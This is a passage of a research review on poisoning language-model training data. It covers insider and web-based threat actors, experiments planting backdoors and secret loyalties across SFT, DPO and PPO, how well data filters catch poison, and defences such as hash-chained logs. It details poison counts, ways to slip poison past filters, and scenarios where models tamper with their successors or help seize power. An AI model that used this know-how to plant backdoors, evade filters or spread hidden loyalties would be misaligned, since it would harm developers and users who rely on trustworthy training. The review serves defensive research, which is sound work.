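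Attackers could also target the filters themselves, since many are models with their own training data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues on a constitutional classifier, a model that screens an assistant's conversations for dangerous content. Just 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, and the classifier's robustness otherwise fell so little that testing with simulated attacks might not have revealed the change.

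### Who has inside access

| Actor | What they can change | Main advantage | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employee | Data, code and reward instructions that the job covers | Knows which edits look routine | Edits carry the employee's name, and discovery could mean prosecution |
| Intruder with stolen credentials | Whatever the stolen account can reach | Suspicion falls on the account's owner | Has to learn the pipeline unnoticed and can lose access at any time |
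| Misaligned or poisoned model | Data that it writes or grades | Enormous volume, with every copy behaving alike | Developers can store and inspect everything it produces |

An employee's rank affects the kind of threat they pose. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Junior engineers have less authority but handle the data directly. Some company policies have not covered the most capable insiders. In an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the standard for preventing theft of model weights promised controls against basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders controlled by a state.

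An intruder may be able to poison a company's training data without editing anything inside the company. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials, study the company's data filters, and fill public code repositories with poisoned data designed to pass those filters. The same method could work with a public post-training dataset. The company could not detect the attack from its internal edit records, but it might from a record of who had read the filters.

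Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and employees moderately likely ones. They rate financially motivated criminals as much less likely than either, because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better than poisoning a model.

A model can tamper with its successor if the laboratory uses it to write training data or grade answers. It might do so because its training gave it goals that its developers did not intend, or because someone poisoned it earlier. In its report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists poisoning future models' training data among the ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In a passage of the report quoted by NDTV, Anthropic also says it expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch.

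The distinction between employees and models blurs once models work as agents with access to a company's systems. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a case in which unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Such an agent could edit other people's records as well as write bad ones itself.

### Poisoning a training run that has another purpose

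An employee can't easily devote a whole training run to an attack, because colleagues expect the run to produce a useful model. *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues at LASR Labs, builds this constraint into its experiments.

In one threat model, the attacker is an employee or a scheming model who can alter training data or rewards and knows what defences the laboratory uses. The training run is officially meant to make Gemma 3 12B answer more briefly, but the attacker secretly wants to make it fond of either turkeys or the United Kingdom. The attacker also aims to preserve the model's general abilities and keep the attack hidden in both the data and the finished model.

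For the SFT attack, the researchers had a copy of Gemma answer 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, with instructions to love the target and be concise. They deleted answers that mentioned the target, which makes this a form of subliminal learning. For the reward attack, they used GRPO on 500 prompts, after replacing some with prompts that invited the model to discuss the target. One reward favoured short answers, another favoured coherent ones, and a third came from a language model that scored each answer from −1 for hostility towards the target to +1 for praise.

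The researchers measured success with 50 questions in which the model chose between the target and an alternative. The original model chose the target about 20 percent of the time, and they counted 40 percent as success. They also asked the model to name its favourite animal or country. The original model never named the target, and they counted 20 percent as success.

The reward attack worked with 125 poisoned prompts, 25 percent of the total. The SFT attack needed 7,500 poisoned records, or 75 percent. Both attacks raised the target's share of choices above 40 percent, whether the target was turkeys or the United Kingdom. The model became more likely to name the target as its favourite in only two of the four cases, so the attacks produced a mild preference more often than a dominant one.

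In another version of the reward attack, the researchers selected existing Alpaca prompts related to the United Kingdom instead of writing their own. With 250 of these among the 500 prompts, the attack worked about as well as it had with 125 specially written ones. An insider who controls the grader might therefore only need to choose which benign prompts go into the run.

All the attacks also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. By the researchers' standard, a laboratory would catch an attack that damaged the model this much. However, the training for brevity may have caused the drop, since a model that answers in a few words has less room to reason. A developer might then accept the lower score to get shorter answers.

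### What the data filters caught

Draganov and colleagues tested three filters against these attacks and compared them with deleting about 10 percent of the data at random. One filter, a language model judge, looked for suspicious themes in a sample, then checked every record for them. The word filter removed records containing unusually common words, and the semantic filter removed clusters of records that differed in meaning from a clean dataset. The table gives the share of poisoned records removed. For the reward attacks, the number after the slash is the share of clean records wrongly removed.

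| Filter | SFT, turkeys | SFT, UK | Reward, turkeys | Reward, UK, written prompts | Reward, UK, selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 10% | 10% | 7% / 11% | 7% / 11% | 8% / 12% |
| Language model judge | 4% | 10% | 19% / 0% | 7% / 3% | 23% / 16% |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% / 1% | 11% / 1% | 6% / 3% |
| Semantic | 16% | 7% | 68% / 1% | 6% / 0% | 11% / 0% |

The best result was 68 percent, for the semantic filter against the turkey prompts. Turkeys appear in only 0.1 percent of ordinary Alpaca records, compared with 2.2 percent for the United Kingdom, so a cluster of prompts promoting turkeys is easier to notice than one promoting a more common subject.

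Filtering did not weaken the SFT attacks, but the test's design made that likely because every record in the SFT datasets was poisoned. A filter that caught half of them would have left 5,000 records, all poisoned, and phantom transfer later turned out to depend on the percentage of poisoned records. The test shows that these filters could barely recognise the poison, but not how well a filter could work on a mixed dataset.

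The reward attacks became weaker after filtering in nearly every case. But for the United Kingdom, they weakened about as much after random deletion, which leaves the proportion of poisoned prompts almost unchanged. Chance variation between reinforcement learning runs may therefore explain much of the drop.

Filters of this kind also wrongly flag clean safety data. The researchers ran two of them on a clean collection of harmful prompts of the sort developers use to teach refusals. With the filters set to flag 10 percent of clean data, the semantic filter flagged 13.6 percent of this collection and the word filter flagged 77.6 percent. A laboratory would probably have to exempt its safety data from the word filter, and an insider could hide poison in the exempted data.

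Most of the actors in earlier sections could not reach such high poison rates. Three quarters of Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data would be about 1.6 million records. An employee who controls how the data is generated could reach that share by changing one instruction, and a model that writes most of the answers could reach it too. But these rates are for a general preference with no trigger, so they are a poor guide to how many records an insider would need for a backdoor, which could be a few dozen.

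The filters tested against the reward attack examined only the prompts, not the grader's instructions. Those instructions openly asked the grader to reward affection for turkeys or the United Kingdom, so anyone who read them would have discovered the attack. A grader that had the preference itself would leave no such evidence, but the experiment doesn't show that a model would grade this way without being told to.

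If the filters fail, a laboratory can still question the finished model. In the phantom transfer experiments, Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences and had GPT-5 judge whether something seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged every evaluation of the ordinary attack promoting Ronald Reagan, but also 30 percent of evaluations of a clean model. The method worked much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

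### Hidden loyalties with and without a password

Some researchers worry most about models that secretly serve a person or state. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, considers such models and describes three attacks.

In the first, the model pursues the hidden goal all the time, without a password to activate it. Once AI does nearly all AI research, the model tampers with the training of its successors so that they share its loyalty to its principal, the person or group it serves. The successors eventually seize power for that principal.

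In the second case, the loyalty stays dormant until the model reads a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or into the instructions that every copy of the model receives. Copies that read it pass it on to others, and the affected copies then tamper with later models.

In the third attack, a password removes the model's safety restrictions, so that it follows any instruction without needing to be loyal to anyone. An insider could use such a model to plant loyalties in its successors, or to take over the models meant to report suspicious behaviour. Forethought finds this attack much less worrying but thinks it may be harder to prevent. It is also the closest to existing experiments, such as those in which Souly and colleagues planted backdoors.

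How well a company could resist depends on its security. Forethought describes three levels, which it calls plans.

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the trained model for hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model or its instructions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can train a disloyal copy separately and swap it for the real model after testing, which is easier than poisoning the main model's data. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were at the Plan C level. Under Plan B, the attacker has to corrupt the model that the company tests, but can do so with data that the company never recorded. Plan A prevents the use of unrecorded data and gives investigators the complete training data to search.

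### How much data a loyalty takes

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a limited version of such a loyalty into Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action if it would benefit a particular politician. They refused when the action would benefit someone else or when the user didn't hold such views. In new conversations that met both conditions, models of all three sizes encouraged harmful action about 70 percent of the time.

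The loyalty took far more data to train than an ordinary backdoor. A backdoor linking a fixed phrase to a fixed response worked every time after about 900 training samples, while the loyalty needed the full set of roughly 60,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger then diluted the poison with ordinary chats until it made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent of the data. The behaviour still appeared in 56 to 65 percent of test conversations. But they kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000 in every run, so the result doesn't show that a small number of poisoned records would be enough.

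Testers who didn't know the politician's name found nothing with any of five standard methods. When they knew it, the best method succeeded in 17 percent of attempts on the undiluted models and 3 percent on the diluted ones. Detection may have been difficult partly because the behaviour was fragile. An automated auditor held 300 conversations with the diluted models and triggered it in only three. A loyalty that rarely appears outside conversations like those in the training data is hard to detect, but also of limited use to its principal.

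Inspecting the data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each mixture and rated how worrying they were. At the 12.5 percent poison rate, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125 percent, one of three was. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single real example is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when the poison is this blatant and common. If an insider had hidden 90 records among Olmo 3 Instruct's 2.15 million, a sample of 100 would have about a 0.4 percent chance of including any.

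### Whether catastrophe is still far off

Forethought thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI is as good as human experts at AI research. Its main scenarios depend on models controlling the development of their successors. While people do most of that work, a secretly loyal model has fewer chances to pass on its loyalty, and people have more chances to notice. Forethought also believed tests could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of January 2026. Banerjee and Aarne say current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on someone else's behalf.

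Progress during 2026 has brought that threshold much closer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October, says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI as soon as early 2027. Forethought's condition in January amounted to "much more capable than today", which could therefore describe models only a year or so later.

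This changes the timing more than the argument. A loyal model would still have to get through testing, alter its successors' training unnoticed and keep doing so over several generations, but there is less time to prepare. Forethought expected that companies would probably reach Plan A before the danger arrived, partly because capable AI would help them build the necessary systems. It also warned that they were more likely to be at Plan B if superhuman AI came within a few years.

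Some of the most capable models may also never receive public scrutiny. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and said its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. According to TheZvi, Anthropic's August risk report covers a stronger model intended only for internal use. Such a model would have more opportunity to affect its successors, and evaluators would have no evidence from public use to rely on.

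### The ByteDance intern

A large AI company has already accused an insider of sabotaging model training. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with AI training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). ByteDance then sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

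ByteDance alleges that an intern tampered with a project's code in June and July 2024 because of a dispute over resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) also mentions alleged unauthorised modifications. ByteDance made these claims as the plaintiff, before any ruling. The scale of the damage is disputed. Fortune's headline put it at $10 million, while ByteDance denied rumours that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 graphics processors, according to Marketing-Interactive. The company said the interference affected a research project and none of its official products.

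The alleged interference was meant to disrupt a colleague's or team's work and doesn't amount to data poisoning. A poisoner wants the run to finish normally and the model to reach users, and a disrupted run gives people a reason to investigate. The case is still relevant because, if the allegations are true, an intern had enough access to interfere for two months. It also shows why recording changes to data isn't enough, since altered code could change the data as the training program loads it, as in Entezami and Naseh's experiments.

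### Tamper-evident records and second approvals

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that laboratories log every change to training data and store the log where nobody can quietly rewrite it. One way to do this is to link the entries with hashes, the digital fingerprints that LiteLLM used to check its releases:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, which records who changed which file, when and why, and the file's new fingerprint. H is the hash function, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash value for the previous entry. If someone alters entry 40, h₄₀ changes, and so does every value after it. The laboratory keeps a copy of the latest value on storage that can't be overwritten, or with an outside organisation, so an insider who rewrites the log can't make it match the copy.

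The training program also has to fingerprint the data it reads so that the laboratory can compare the fingerprint with that of the last approved version. Otherwise someone could log one file and train on another. Even a perfect log only proves that a change happened, because an employee can add 90 poisoned records and have them logged as corrections.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore also recommend that several people authorise changes to a dataset. This works best for short texts. A second person can read a new sentence in a grader's instructions in a few seconds, and would have spotted the instruction to reward praise of turkeys. With 10,000 new records, the approver will probably read only a summary and a small sample. It also works better if the approver is assigned at random, because a dishonest engineer who chooses the approver can pick an accomplice every time, while random assignment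 would rarely select one.

Other recommendations protect the filters. A laboratory can plant known bad records to check that a filter still catches them, and can divide knowledge of the filters between teams so that no single employee knows how to evade them all. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that such measures slow people down, and that secrecy concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole system.

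Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development activities and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. As of October 2026 this was still a goal. Anthropic's description of it does not mention requiring a second person to approve edits to data.

The company is further along in checking which model is running. It has built a prototype that tests whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and it now signs all internal traffic between its models and the systems that use them. It has found one harmless fault through the signatures. These checks would help against the swapped models in Forethought's Plan C, while the central records would move the company towards Plan A.

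Anthropic has also checked a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, looking for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check, described in *Previous goals*, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later repeat also found nothing. This is mildly reassuring about blatant poison. But Anthropic designed the check to find conflicts that Claude can detect, and a sample could easily miss a few dozen records. If the reviewing model were itself compromised, it might also approve the poisoned records.

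## Attacks on several training stages

Preference training and reinforcement learning usually follow SFT, and they can weaken a backdoor planted during SFT, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. In the most direct experiments, clean preference training almost eliminated such a backdoor, but a small amount of poisoned preference data kept it working. Other backdoors, planted with far more data, have survived clean training.

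### Two datasets and one trigger

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. Their SFT set had 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. They poisoned a refusal example by adding an everyday sentence to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. For preference training, they used the red-teaming comparisons from HH-RLHF and poisoned them as Rando and Tramèr had, but with the same everyday sentence in place of their code word.

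The models went through SFT then DPO, SFT then PPO, or all three in that order. The researchers gave each final model 250 new harmful requests containing the trigger sentence and counted how many it complied with. This count includes replies that agree to a request without fulfilling it, such as one of their examples, which only offers to help. They therefore also scored the replies with a clean reward model, which tends to score more detailed harmful answers lower.

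Right after SFT, 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90 percent. After clean DPO or clean PPO, the rate was near zero in all four models. In the smallest Qwen model, even 180 poisoned examples left no measurable backdoor after clean DPO. The clean comparisons never contained the trigger sentence, so the models must have generalized what they learned about harmful requests to requests with the sentence attached. A test of 250 prompts can miss a weak backdoor, because the true rate could still be about 1 percent even if none of the 250 succeeds.

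When Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the DPO data, the backdoor survived. They call the contrast a "single-attacker illusion" because poison that looks harmless when tested alone can be harmful when combined with other poison.

### Converting the percentages to records

The main evidence for splitting an attack across SFT and DPO comes from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Sanderson and colleagues compare strategies with a "fixed total budget" of 1.5 percent, which can be 1.5 percent of the DPO preference set, or 0.5 percent of the refusal examples in the SFT data plus 1 percent of the preference set. However, the SFT and DPO percentages are shares of different sets of examples.

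Sanderson and colleagues don't give the size of the preference set, but *CLHA* (2024), a paper on another alignment method, lists 42,537 training comparisons in the same subset. Assuming that Sanderson and colleagues used the whole subset, the strategies look like this:

| SFT poison rate | DPO poison rate | Approximate poisoned records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 + 0 = 180 | 0% |
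| 2% | 0.5% | 90 + 213 = 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 23 + 425 = 448 | 100% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 0 + 638 = 638 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 0 + 851 = 851 | 100% |

The split attack used about 30 percent fewer records than the DPO attack it beat, so "splitting a fixed budget" does not describe the result. This strengthens the finding, since 23 demonstrations more than replaced 213 preference pairs. But counting records overturns another of the paper's comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues write that the "greater total budget" of 2 percent SFT poison and 0.5 percent DPO poison reached only 60.8 percent success. In records, that budget was a third smaller than the one that reached 100 percent, so its weaker result is unsurprising.

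The gap between 92.8 and 100 percent is only 18 of the 250 test prompts, and the researchers chose the 0.5 percent SFT rate after seeing which combinations worked best, so a repeat of the experiment might find a smaller gap. They also call the two attacks "additive", but the term is loose because SFT poison that had no effect when followed by clean DPO clearly helped when followed by poisoned DPO.

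The counts may not apply to other models, since Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison a random 4 percent of the same comparisons before Llama 2 became visibly more harmful.

### Why PPO needs both kinds of poison

With PPO, neither attack worked alone. Poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's data, or about 2,130 comparisons, had almost no effect on an assistant whose SFT data was clean. Adding 90 poisoned SFT examples to the same reward-model poison produced a working backdoor in the larger models. In Llama 3, about 23 poisoned SFT examples were enough to make replies to triggered requests measurably more harmful. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted the combination even when the researchers poisoned 10 percent of the comparisons.

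An inconsistency slightly weakens the evidence. According to its caption, the paper's main chart of success rates for SFT and PPO shows results from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the text describes that model as entirely resistant. The separate results for Llama 3 are clearer, and there triggered replies became more harmful only when both datasets were poisoned.

PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model helps explain why. If a triggered request has two possible outcomes, compliance and refusal, the best solution is

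odds after PPO = odds before PPO × e^(Δr/β)

The odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing. Δr is the reward for complying minus the reward for refusing, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Sanderson and colleagues used a β of 0.3. Suppose a clean reward model scores compliance 2 points lower than refusal and a poisoned one scores it 2 points higher. With that β, PPO divides the odds by about 790 under the clean model and multiplies them by the same factor under the poisoned one. These scores and the starting probabilities below are invented.

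| SFT data | Reward model | Compliance before PPO | Compliance after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Clean | 90% | 1.1% |
| Clean | Poisoned | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 90% | 99.99% |

Real training is even less favourable to an attacker who poisons only the reward model, because a reply that appears once in 100,000 attempts would probably not appear in a single pass through 2,130 triggered prompts.

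The attack by Rando and Tramèr did survive PPO at the same 5 percent poisoning rate, and they report that it works even with clean SFT data. The 4,500 explicit refusals in the later experiment may explain the difference, because they would have made harmful replies rarer at the start of PPO.

When SFT, DPO and PPO ran in order, a clean DPO stage largely blocked attacks that began in SFT, leaving little for a poisoned reward model to revive in either Llama 3 or the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Poison planted during DPO, or split between SFT and DPO, lasted into PPO much better. One trustworthy set of safety preferences could therefore protect a developer against poison from the SFT supplier, but probably not against poison that enters later.

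### Attackers who don't share a trigger

The combined attacks above all used one trigger, so they model a single attacker with access to both datasets, or several attackers who agreed on the trigger. A worker who both writes demonstrations and compares answers has such access. If 40 people had shared the work on these two datasets equally, each would have supplied about 112 refusal examples and 1,060 comparisons. To carry out the split attack, one person would then have to poison about 20 percent of their refusals and 40 percent of their comparisons. An attack on the comparisons alone would require poisoning 60 percent of that person's comparisons and would work slightly less well.

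Sanderson and colleagues also tested independent attackers with different triggers, using Llama 3. They poisoned 1 percent of the refusals (45 examples) and either 1 percent of the DPO data or 3 percent of the reward model's data. The clean reward model gave these average scores after DPO:

| Trigger in the request | Average score (lower means more harmful) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.14 |
| SFT attacker's | 0.44 |
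| DPO attacker's | −5.23 |

When a request contained both triggers, the scores closely matched those for the DPO attacker's trigger alone. After PPO, the SFT attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the other attacker's had almost none. Independent attackers therefore gained little from each other, and most of the danger the paper attributes to multiple adversaries requires them to coordinate.

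Independent attackers can disrupt each other's backdoors. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor on top of an existing one in 115 experiments with Qwen3-8B. The second erased the first about 56 percent of the time. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the first backdoor never kept its original action. It either disappeared or was "rerouted", so that the first attacker's trigger set off the second attacker's action.

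A single attacker can plant several backdoors at once to protect against a later backdoor erasing them. When Huang and colleagues started with two to four backdoors in a model, adding another erased only about 36 percent of the original ones.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training, contrasts with the clean DPO and PPO results. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and insecure code when it gave the next. They trained other models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a deployment marker appeared. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove either behaviour, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

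Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the model for misbehaving on them. In some settings, it taught backdoored models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that similar phrases no longer set off the behaviour. A tester trying plausible phrases would then have been less likely to find the backdoor after the training than before.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the hostile-phrase backdoor in Llama models and tried to remove it with SFT on either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. Training on pirate-style answers changes how the model responds to every prompt. Some of the backdoored models were "distilled", meaning they were trained on answers another model wrote after reasoning privately about its hidden goal. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn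 gradients into weight changes.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

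These results support the original finding that ordinary safety training can fail, but they also show how much the outcome depends on the details of training. Distillation weakened the backdoors here, whereas the original paper found that it strengthened them. Tripling the learning rate of the pirate training cut the number of steps needed more than tenfold. In some runs the backdoor faded early in the clean training and then returned as the same training continued, so a single test at the wrong moment would have wrongly suggested that it was gone. The successful removals also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

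### Why some backdoors survive

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen models used as coding agents. The backdoor made the models send a file of passwords to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. The researchers then trained the models on 5,000 clean records of agents at work and applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. This is model poisoning, because the attacker supplies the whole model, but the later training resembles what a victim of a poisoned dataset might do.

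| Model size | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT caused nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. That is six more cases out of 100, which could be chance. The more reliable finding is that GRPO with a reward for completing tasks did not remove what remained of the backdoor after SFT.

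To explain the drop during SFT, Zhan and colleagues consider how one small step of clean training changes the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor is strong. In simplified form:

L_b(θ − ηg) ≈ L_b(θ) − η (g · g_b)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the clean loss, and g_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss. If the two gradients point in opposite directions, g · g_b is negative, and the clean step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens it. If they are nearly orthogonal, the step barely affects the backdoor. A backdoor that starts with a lower loss can also tolerate a larger increase before it stops working. In the experiments, stronger backdoors and those with more compatible gradients survived SFT better.

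The same reasoning explains much of the disagreement between *Sleeper Agents* and Sanderson and colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues ran clean DPO on harmful requests and preferred the safer reply, which directly opposes the planted behaviour. By contrast, training on ordinary helpful answers teaches a model little about what to do after a deployment marker. The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also used DPO on safety preferences, taken from HH-RLHF. The training had essentially no effect on a backdoor that made models run an attacker's commands.

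The triggers differed too. A harmful request that ends with an everyday sentence still looks much like any other harmful request, so safety training on ordinary harmful requests easily carries over to it. A rare marker makes the input more distinctive. Cao and colleagues, whose research Li and colleagues summarise, found something similar with long and short triggers in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Backdoors with long triggers survived several rounds of renewed safety training, while those with short triggers were nearly useless after the first round. With a short trigger, the harmful request still dominated the model's internal activity, so safety training on such requests overwrote the backdoor.

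The replication also used far more poison. Most of its models trained on about 450,000 examples, half of them with the marker, while the clean DPO tests used at most 180 poisoned SFT examples. More backdoor training generally made the replication's models harder to clean. But the hardest model to clean had the fewest examples, about 50,000 with the marker, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation.

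Model size explains less of the difference in results than it might seem to. The original *Sleeper Agents* experiments used Claude models, and Sanderson and colleagues tested nothing above 8 billion parameters, but in the replication the small Llama retained the planted behaviour at least as well as the large one. No experiment has varied the amount of poison, the trigger and the clean data separately, so their individual effects are unknown. If an outside supplier can place only a few dozen records, the results of Sanderson and colleagues are the better guide when the developer's later training covers the planted behaviour. When it doesn't, their results probably overstate how much that training protects the model.

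### Erased or dormant

A success rate of zero can mean that training removed a backdoor or only that something now suppresses it. The replication found a clear case of suppression. Pirate training stopped the hostile phrase, but the backdoor returned after the researchers trained the models to speak normally again.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests this more systematically. The researchers edited the LoRA weights that contained a backdoor, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. They then fine-tuned the repaired model on five poisoned examples. After one pass the backdoor worked 100 percent of the time, while a model that had never contained it stayed at zero after the same training. The repaired model's loss on the five examples was 0.40, compared with 2.27 for the other model, so it had evidently kept most of what the backdoor needed to work.

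Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training likewise "merely deactivated" the SFT backdoor. Their two-stage experiments don't establish this. In the runs where the backdoor worked, the preference data was poisoned from the start, so the backdoor never went dormant and then returned. Only the three-stage run with clean DPO had clean training first and poison afterwards, and there the backdoor largely failed to return. Clean DPO may have removed most of it, or the poisoned reward model may have been too weak to revive it. Retraining the model on a few poisoned examples after clean DPO, and comparing it with a model that had never been trained on the poison, would help decide between these explanations.

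### What single-stage tests miss

Testing one training stage at a time can miss an attack that spans several. Suppose a developer assesses the risk from an SFT supplier by poisoning a few dozen of the supplier's records, running the usual clean DPO and measuring the attack's success rate. In the experiments above, that rate would have been zero, even though the same records could sharply reduce the amount of poison needed in the preference data. Testing only the preference data can also miss an attack, because PPO with a poisoned reward model can produce a harmless assistant if the SFT data is clean but a backdoored one if the SFT data is poisoned too.

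Contamination limits are also misleading if each team sets its own. An SFT team that tolerates 0.1 percent and a preference team that tolerates 1 percent would together have allowed the attack that reached 100 percent, since 23 examples are 0.09 percent of the full SFT set. A better test is to poison both datasets with the same trigger, run the whole pipeline, and repeat for each pair of stages that one supplier could reach.

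Test results can also go out of date when a developer reuses a model. A laboratory may later train the same SFT model on new preferences, as the Olmo team built Instruct on the Think SFT model. If the first version passed its tests because clean DPO had suppressed a backdoor, that suppression doesn't carry over to the second version, because its training starts from the SFT model.

These tests measure how vulnerable a pipeline is to a trigger the developer has chosen. To find a real attacker's trigger, the developer can look for text that recurs across datasets, because the combined attacks depend on using the same trigger in each. A sentence that appears in 23 demonstrations might look like a coincidence, but it would be hard to explain innocently if it also appeared in 425 preference pairs, always next to a harmful answer or an odd label. Finding the overlap requires searching both datasets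 together, which is difficult if different teams or vendors hold them. An attacker could still evade a search for repeated text by using a subject or a writing style as the trigger.

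## How this differs from poisoning web text for pretraining

An attacker can also poison a model by putting text on the web and waiting for developers to collect it for pretraining. The attacker doesn't need to work for the developer, hold a vendor contract or publish a popular dataset. However, the attacker can't be sure that any developer will use the text, and the poison has to survive all of the developer's post-training.

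### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces two ways an attacker can get chosen content into web datasets. One exploits datasets that contain only web addresses, so each developer has to download the content. An attacker can buy a listed domain that has expired and serve different content from it.

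An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, for less than $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten datasets and logged over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The attacker would control the images but not the captions, so this price is only a rough guide to the cost of poisoning a language model's text.

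The other method targets Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a snapshot. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. Each snapshot takes nearly a day and covers articles in a fixed order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach article i:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the snapshot's starting time, and t₀′ and tᵢ′ are the corresponding times for the previous snapshot. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia. The share was higher for most other languages they studied, reaching up to 25.3 percent. They acknowledge that Wikipedia's blocks and editing limits would reduce these figures.

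Carlini and colleagues edited no Wikipedia articles, and their domains returned only error messages. They also looked for signs of real attacks on two image datasets and found none. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) nevertheless lists "manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION" among real cases of poisoning.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, convert the estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia into a share of Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo models. They take Wikipedia to be 4.3 percent of Dolma, which puts the attacker's share at about 0.27 percent. The 4.3 percent looks much too high. Dolma has about three trillion tokens, so Wikipedia would have to supply about 130 billion, but the English edition has only around five billion words. On that basis, the attacker's share would be closer to 0.01 percent.

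### Changes since 2023

Six of the image datasets now come with hashes, so a developer can check that an image hasn't changed. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking articles in random order or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed recent edits. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't report a fix.

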